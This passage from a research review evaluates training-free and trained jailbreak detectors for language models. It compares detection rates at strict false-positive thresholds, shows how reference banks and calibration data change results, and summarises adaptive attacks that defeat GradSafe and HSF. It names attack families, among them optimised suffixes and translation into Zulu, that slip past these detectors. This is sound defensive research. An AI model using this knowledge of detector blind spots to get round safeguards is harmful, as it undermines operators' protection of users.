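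A larger sample of Dolly prompts would not have solved the problem. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat led to fewer false alarms on real users' prompts. The likely cause is that Dolly prompts are unusually easy to recognise as harmless, especially for MTK and the probe, which both had other Dolly prompts among their labelled examples. Low scores on Dolly lead to a low threshold, which the more varied prompts of real users then exceed. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other dataset than thresholds set on Dolly, though not perfectly.

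Raising the thresholds to flag only about 5% of ToxicChat prompts reduced detection. On Llama 2, MTK's mean TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

This largely explains why MTK looked better in its developers' paper. Zhang and colleagues reported that it caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues nearly reproduced that result with a Dolly threshold, catching 39 of 42 GCG prompts, but caught only 18 of the 42 with a ToxicChat threshold. The two teams' mean AUROCs for MTK were within 0.02 of each other on every model, so they agree on how well it ranks prompts but disagree on how many attacks it catches at a threshold an operator could use.

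*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a related task, checking text against written rules such as data protection law. Its training-free detector computes a direction in the hidden states from about ten labelled pairs per dataset. The detector's mean AUROC was 0.849 when the pairs came from the test dataset and 0.728 when that dataset was left out. The direction was therefore still useful on new data, but carrying a fixed threshold from one domain to another raised false-positive rates to as high as 77% to 94%.

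Trained guards had a similar problem in that study. Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.158 at its built-in threshold and 0.804 after recalibration with ten labelled pairs. It had learned to recognise unsafe content rather than violations of regulations, so its built-in threshold was far from the best one for the new task.

### Why AUROC misleads when false alarms must be rare

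AUROC is the area under a curve that plots TPR against false-positive rate. Writing $u$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(u)\,du$$

A deployed detector might have to keep its false-positive rate $u$ below 0.01. That part of the curve contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a detector that catches no jailbreaks there can still have an AUROC of up to 0.99. A detector that catches none below a false-positive rate of 0.05 can still reach 0.95.

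MTK's results on Llama 3 come close to this extreme. Its AUROC was 0.918 for SAA, which combines a template with an optimised suffix, but at the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts it caught one of 500 attacks. An AUROC of 0.918 means that, on average, an SAA prompt scored below 8.2% of harmless prompts, or 41 of the 500 tested. Only 16 of those 500 were flagged at the threshold, so an SAA prompt could score higher than most harmless prompts and still be missed.

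MTK caught 0.2% of attacks at a measured false-positive rate of 3.2%. With the same AUROC of 0.918, it would have caught about 55% at that rate if the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width. Detection at a low false-positive rate depends on how many attacks score above nearly all harmless prompts, which AUROC doesn't measure.

All the SAA prompts in the original data contain the same harmful request, so the failure could have been specific to that request. To check, the researchers built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of them, and 96.9% of the same prompts without the suffix.

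In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and target model, at least one attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20% at the 5% setting. Without SAA, nine combinations still had such a gap, and eight of those involved harmful requests translated into Zulu.

Moving the threshold can't fix HiddenDetect's failure on SAA. Its AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.090, so SAA prompts nearly always scored lower than harmless ones. For MTK, by contrast, a slightly lower threshold was enough to catch every SAA prompt on Llama 2.

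Tests on models that also accept images support the same conclusion. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), most of the existing detectors caught few or no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. GradSafe and HiddenDetect did moderately well, but their results varied greatly by model and attack.

### Detection at 1% and 5%

This table gives the mean TPR over the twelve attack families in Tehabsim and colleagues' study. In each cell, the first figure is for thresholds set to flag 1% of ToxicChat prompts and the second is for 5%.

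| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

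At the 1% setting, even the best internal detector missed more than half of the attacks on every model. The linear probe led on three of the four models at 1%, and MTK led on three at 5%.

Comparing MTK with the probe tells us most about training, because both used the same 1,600 labelled prompts. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 1.8 to 2.9 times as many attacks as MTK on the two Llama models and Mistral. One possible reason is that MTK looks for anything unusual. Real users write some very unusual harmless prompts, and at a strict setting, a few of these are enough to push the threshold above most attacks' scores. The probe instead learns which differences separate harmful from harmless prompts.

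The detectors' measured false-positive rates differed, which affects some of these comparisons. On Vicuna at the 1% setting, MTK flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts and the probe 1.2%, so MTK's lead there is partly due to a looser threshold. The same is true of its lead on Mistral at the 5% setting, where MTK flagged 4.8% and the probe 2.8%. The test used 500 harmless prompts, so a rate of 1% is five prompts, and small differences at that setting mean little.

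The perplexity filter had a mean AUROC of 0.574 on Llama 2 and 0.595 on Llama 3, far below MTK's. But at the 1% setting, it caught more attacks than MTK on Llama 2 and nearly as many on Llama 3. It caught every SAA prompt on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, while each internal detector caught at most 0.2% of them. It was much weaker on fluent attacks, so Tehabsim and colleagues recommend it as a complement to internal detectors.

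They caution that the table is "not a ranking of detectors". They adapted GradSafe themselves for every model except Llama 2 and used a text-only adaptation of HiddenDetect. The probe was trained without jailbreak prompts and on far less data than production systems such as Anthropic's, so its results are weak evidence of how those systems perform.

### Changing the reference bank

Most detectors in the study depend on labelled prompts. The effect of the choice of prompts is easy to test in MTK, because its bank can be changed without retraining a language model. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in the bank, then refitted MTK's isolation forest and recalibrated its threshold. In one version, the new prompts resembled SAA attacks but did not overlap with the test set. In a control version, they were ordinary harmful prompts from the same dataset as the ones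 they replaced.

The table shows the TPR at the 5% setting, averaged over three banks of each type.

| Target model | SAA, original bank | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-like prompts | Other families, original bank | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
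| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, only the SAA-like prompts improved detection of SAA, and detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven points on average. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so the SAA-like prompts probably did not cause that drop.

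Adding examples of an attack can make detection worse. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and detection of everything else fell by about four fifths.

The way MTK ranks neighbours helps explain these results. On the two Llama models and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious anchors among their nearest neighbours than harmless prompts did, so they looked more harmless by MTK's measure. Once the bank contained SAA-like prompts labelled malicious, these could rank nearer than the harmless anchors and make an SAA prompt's trajectory unusual. On Mistral, SAA prompts already had more malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did, which fits the higher detection rate on that model with the original bank.

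Even a random change of bank can change detection rates. With the test prompts and the isolation forest's random settings held fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across banks drawn from the same sources. In some cases, though, the differences between banks were no larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts, so the choice of bank is not always the main cause of variation.

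The published version of MTK uses one fixed random seed per model, which determines the bank, the sample of attacks and the isolation forest. Out of about 50 seeds, the published one had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2, so an operator who builds a new bank will probably get somewhat worse results. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds.

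Zhang and colleagues' own tests also suggest that the bank's size and the source of its anchors affect detection. On Llama 2, mean AUROC over three attacks was 0.838 with 200 anchors of each type, 0.938 with the default 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. When they took all the harmless anchors from one dataset and all the malicious ones from another, AUROC averaged 0.880 across dataset pairs.

A few bad records can also have a measurable effect. Three misformatted prompts in the malicious half of the Llama 2 bank often ranked close to SAA prompts. MTK ranked SAA prompts better when a bank contained more of these misformatted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 banks. Replacing them with properly formatted malicious prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA, so part of MTK's apparent ability to detect SAA came from the formatting errors.

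### Adaptive attackers

Attackers who know how a detector works can usually make it much less effective, whether or not it is trained. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to each detector and set the thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts. GradSafe caught 12% of the adapted suffix attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. HSF, a small classifier trained on hidden states, caught 28% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. MTK did much better, but its own developers designed the attacks on it. The low detection rates in Tehabsim and colleagues' study are for attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

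Complete commercial systems have the same weakness, although some have become much harder to break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that experts now take longer to find them in some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, gives estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models, which differ more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

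## Whether training-free detection is under-explored, and why

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI all use trained probes to read their models' hidden states. Training-free detectors that read the same signals have come mostly from academic papers, which might suggest that the field has neglected them. One way to check is to count the published methods.

### Counting the guardrails in one survey

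The survey by Wang and colleagues lists 45 guardrails in a table, the newest from April 2025. The table shows when each guardrail acts but not whether it trains weights, so the columns below are based on how each method works.

| Source of the signal | Fits no weights | Fits weights | Has both versions or is hard to place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the target model | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
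| Target model's token probabilities, answers or verdicts | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Text, read by rules or another model | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 5 | 45 |

The top row contains the ten guardrails that the survey marks as working during the target model's processing:

| Guardrail | What someone fits or stores | Training-free detector? |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | Reference gradients | Yes |
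| Gradient Cuff | A threshold | Yes |
| JBShield | Two directions and two averages | Yes |
| EEG-Defender | Hidden states of reference prompts | Yes |
| MirrorShield | Harmless prompts with the same structure as the user's | Doubtful |
| Token Highlighter | Two settings | No, because it weakens tokens without flagging prompts |
| HSF | Small neural network | No |
| RSAA | Decision trees | No |
| LLMGuardrail | Neural network | No |
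| Circuit Breaking | The target model's weights | No |

By a strict count, four of the 45 guardrails (9%) use signals from inside the target model to detect jailbreaks without fitting weights. MirrorShield's classification is doubtful because the survey's table lists it as working inside the model, but the text also discusses it alongside methods that compare answers. Counting token probabilities and answers as the model's own signals would add four more: SmoothLLM, JailGuard, LLM Self Defense and the perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues.

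Some placements in the other rows are also judgement calls. Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity detector counts as trained here because its final version uses a classifier, although the survey groups it with statistical scores. SelfDefend and erase-and-check each have both a prompted and a fine-tuned version.

The table shows a shortage of methods that use the target model's internals, not of training-free methods in general. More than a third of the guardrails fit no weights. This is true of six of the ten methods that use the model's internals, compared with six of the 30 guardrails that read text.

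By contrast, Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, compare it with 19 other detectors and classify 13 of them as using latent features, gradients or output probabilities. They chose these detectors for a paper about internal signals, so the list is not a fair sample of the field. Labels also differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues rate JailGuard's training cost as "high", whereas *JailDAM* (2025), which presents a detector for vision-language models, lists it as training-free with a training cost of zero.

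### Methods published since the survey

The survey's table was incomplete when it appeared. It omits HiddenDetect and *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025), which proposed training-free moderation using prototypes in the model's latent space. Many more methods followed in 2026. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) introduces LatentBiopsy, which measures how far a prompt's hidden state is from those of safe prompts. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to the digits 0 to 9 when it grades a prompt. SALLIE, like kNNGuard, searches for nearest neighbours among hidden states.

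The number of trained detectors using the same signals also grew. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, which combines features from many layers in a small classifier. *AISA* (2026) trains probes on selected attention heads, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains small neural networks on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B.

Some methods are hard to classify as either trained or training-free. ConceptGuard (2025) applies symbolic rules to features from sparse autoencoders. It leaves the language model unchanged, but somebody has to train the autoencoders. NExT-Guard also leaves the model unchanged and relies on trained autoencoders.

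| Year | Own signals, no weights fitted | Own signals, weights fitted | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HiddenDetect, latent prototypes, Free Jailbreak Detection | Single-Pass Detection, SafeQuant, Anthropic's first probes | ConceptGuard |
| 2026 | Gradient-Controlled Decoding, LatentBiopsy, SelfGrader, embedding noise, entropy trends, kNNGuard, TrajGuard, RTV, SALLIE | ALERT, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, SIREN, AISA, *Safety Beyond the Interface*, production probes at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Reflection AI | MTK, NExT-Guard |

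This list isn't exhaustive, but it has twelve training-free methods, three times the survey's strict count. The gap in the number of methods has clearly narrowed.

The evidence on these detectors has also improved, but the newer results are mostly less favorable. In late 2026, other researchers tested GradSafe on whole conversations, kNNGuard on long prompts, and MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect at strict thresholds. Each study found conditions in which detection was far worse than in the developers' tests. None of the studies used a target model with more than about 8 billion parameters, whereas paid red-teamers have tested Anthropic's probes on a frontier model.

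Even the better studies measure only part of what an operator wants to know. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. They therefore report how many attack prompts a detector catches and do not estimate how much harm it prevents.

Deployment has changed least. The published accounts of production systems that read hidden states describe trained probes. The nearest exception is Anthropic's self-assessment, which uses Claude's written verdict rather than its hidden states. The security company Mindgard developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University. This shows commercial interest, but not that any customers rely on it.

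### What researchers say is missing

Many papers on jailbreak detection begin by identifying a gap, but they rarely mean the same one.

| Source | What it describes as neglected | What it offers | Does the proposal fit weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Detection with no jailbreak templates in the training data | ALERT | Yes |
| Jiao and colleagues | Safety information in a model's internal layers | SIREN | Yes |
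| Chen and colleagues | Detection without a second model or repeated runs | Free Jailbreak Detection | No, but a second version does |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Knowledge of which internal properties reveal harmful intent | Entropy trends | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Tests of content filters against jailbreaks | A comparison of filters | Not applicable |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | Guardrails that do not depend on fine-tuning | kNNGuard | No |

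Only the last row is close to the claim that training-free detection is under-explored, and it is about guardrails in general, including those that keep a chatbot on topic. Lin and colleagues write that "few studies" address detection without jailbreak templates. Their claim is about which examples a detector has seen, and both a trained probe and a reference bank can be built without those templates.

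Jiao and colleagues show most clearly that a detector can use a model's internal signals and still need training. They argue that guard models use only the last layer, and they train a classifier, SIREN, that also uses the other layers. SIREN has 250 times fewer trainable parameters than the guard models it is compared with, so training it takes less compute.

### Access to the model

Most researchers and customers can't read the internal signals of commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) gives this as a reason to study detectors that need only the model's answers. Piet and colleagues likewise say that methods using internal representations are limited to open-weight models.

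Limited access to hidden states is a good explanation for why the survey includes few internal detectors. It doesn't explain why companies with full access chose trained detectors, because a trained probe and a training-free reference bank use the same hidden states.

SelfGrader partly avoids the problem because it needs only token probabilities. If the target model doesn't provide them, the operator can use another model as the grader. But the signal then comes from that other model, which makes the detector closer to a prompted judge.

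### Moving to a new target model

A guard model that reads text can protect any target model, so a company can train it once and sell or release it to everyone. An own-signal detector needs new references, layers and thresholds for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, had to adapt GradSafe to three of their four target models. With its released settings for Mistral, MTK takes the new prompt's hidden states from one layer and the anchors' from a neighbouring one, a detail that is easy to miss when moving a detector between models.

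This portability is an advantage of guard models that trained probes don't share. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns probe thresholds, which can stop working when the underlying model changes. Portability therefore helps explain why products tend to read text, but it doesn't explain a preference for probes over reference banks.

If anything, frequent model updates should favour training-free detectors, which are quick to rebuild. But their advantage over a linear probe is small. Both require running the labelled prompts through the new model, and fitting the probe to the resulting hidden states then takes very little computation.

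### Whose definition of harm

Training lets an operator enforce a policy the target model has never learned, such as a ban on giving legal advice. A detector that relies on the target's tendency to refuse can only enforce the standard of harm the target has learned. GradSafe's poor results on a model without safety training show how much such a detector can depend on the target's training.

LatentBiopsy provides the best evidence against treating all own signals this way. From the hidden states of 200 safe prompts, it finds $v$, the direction along which they vary most. It then measures the angle between a new prompt's hidden state $h$ and that direction:

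$$\theta(x) = \arccos\frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

The score is the negative log-likelihood of this angle among safe prompts. If the safe angles are normally distributed with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $(\theta-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Both unusually large and unusually small angles can then be suspicious, so we don't need harmful examples to learn which direction to look in.

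The researchers also tested versions of two Qwen models with the refusal behaviour removed. AUROC was still 1.000 in one comparison between harmful and harmless prompts, and stayed within 0.015 of the original models' score in another. Even after the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, they evidently still represented them differently from harmless ones.

However, the models had only 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, and good ranking doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. On the larger model, angles averaged 1.17 radians for safe prompts and about 1.80 for harmful ones. The harmful angles had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05, about a tenth of the safe prompts' standard deviation. If the safe angles follow a bell curve, the average harmful prompt is about 1.3 to 2.1 standard deviations from the safe mean, and between 4% and 21% of safe prompts would be at least that far from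 the mean.

Operators can also supply a policy without training. In kNNGuard the policy is the set of labelled prompts in the bank, and in SelfGrader it is a set of graded examples in the instruction. SelfGrader averages the digits by their probabilities instead of asking the model to write one. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the maliciousness grade $s^+$ is 6. A second instruction produces a harmlessness grade $s^-$, and the final score combines them:

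$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(9 - s^-)$$

With a harmlessness grade of 2, the score is 6.5 out of 9.

The developers prove that, with enough suitable examples, this kind of grade stays within a fixed distance of the ideal one. But that distance includes nine times the model's approximation error, so the guarantee is weak if the model doesn't capture the policy well.

*HoloAegis* (2026), which presents a training-free guardrail based on a bank of anchors, describes a related limit. Its method separates categories of harm better when the examples within a category are similar in meaning. A reference bank can therefore express a narrow policy more reliably than one covering many unlike cases. The study also tested two guard models, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, on the same prompts and found that they failed in different places from the anchor-based method. ShieldGemma, for example, missed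 indirect harms. This is a reason to combine the two approaches, though a combined system would also produce the false alarms of both.

### What avoiding training saves

Fine-tuning a guard model takes substantial data and computation, but training a probe takes little of either. *JailDAM* compares training times for detectors and defences built around 7-billion-parameter models. HiddenDetect needed no training, JailDAM needed 15 minutes, and Adashield-A needed about two hours. An operator who already has labelled prompts saves very little by avoiding such short training.

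Training-free methods that need few or no harmful examples, such as LatentBiopsy and Gradient Cuff, may save the operator the work of labelling prompts. MTK doesn't, because it uses 1,600 labelled prompts. Those prompts could equally train a probe, and in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests that probe usually caught more attacks than MTK at the strictest setting.

Their notation shows the similarity by writing every detector's score as $s(x;R)$, where $R$ is the detector's reference data. $R$ is the bank of anchors for MTK, the reference gradients for GradSafe, and the training set for a probe. A detector can turn $R$ into a score by fitting weights or by storing examples. Either way, the operator still has to ask whether $R$ covers the attacks and whether the calibration prompts resemble real traffic.

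MTK is likely to miss most prompts from at least one attack family, whichever $R$ an operator draws. Tehabsim and colleagues ran it with different random seeds, and in every run at least one family with 50 or more prompts had a TPR below 20% at the 5% setting.

The best reply is that the amounts of data differ enormously. GradSafe uses four reference prompts and kNNGuard 100, while Anthropic trained its first probes on about 70,000. That difference matters a great deal to someone starting with no data, but hardly at all to a company that can generate synthetic examples by the thousand. The most convincing explanation for why the large developers chose probes is therefore that they are easy to train, while limited access better explains the academic record.

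### Where training-free detection would help most

Training-free methods are most useful when a new kind of attack appears and no labelled examples of it exist. An anomaly detector such as RTV or LatentBiopsy can flag a prompt for being unlike its references, without needing examples of the attack. Once analysts have seen the attack, they can add examples to a reference bank.

Anchors that only roughly imitate an attack may be enough to detect it. Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA-like anchors to MTK's bank and also tried shuffled and random variants of them. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, all versions raised detection of SAA to 100%. On Llama 2, the shuffled anchors raised it from 4.0% to 67.0% and the random ones to 37.6%. On Mistral, the random anchors reduced it from 43.8% to zero. An emergency update therefore needs testing against older attacks and ordinary traffic before it goes live, which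 takes longer than building the bank.

Training-free detection also suits small operators of open-weight models. They can read every internal signal, and few have staff to label data. HoloAegis's anchor bank takes up 3.2 megabytes, and comparing a prompt with it takes 0.15 milliseconds, not counting the time to compute the prompt's representation. A 0.8-billion-parameter guard model takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. But the guard comes already trained, and the operator can install it without choosing layers or modifying the serving software. For general harms, downloading a small guard is probably easier. A training-free detector makes more sense if memory is scarce or the policy is unusual.

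Training-free detection may be best suited to policies that change often. Mindgard notes that updating a trained classifier can mean collecting data, then retraining, validating and redeploying the model. A new kNNGuard bank takes only seconds to build, but people first have to choose and label 100 prompts, and they still have to set a threshold and test the detector for the new policy.

The bank also has to match the form of the traffic, such as its length. On a task about unsupported answers, Ronchetti compared the average hidden state of allowed test inputs with that of the allowed examples in a bank of short texts. On Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity was 0.840 for short inputs but 0.179 for inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens. With a bank of longer examples, the average AUROC reached 0.853 at that length but only 0.607 above 1,000 tokens. An operator who changes a policy in seconds may therefore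 need several banks, and even a well-matched bank may not be enough for the longest inputs.
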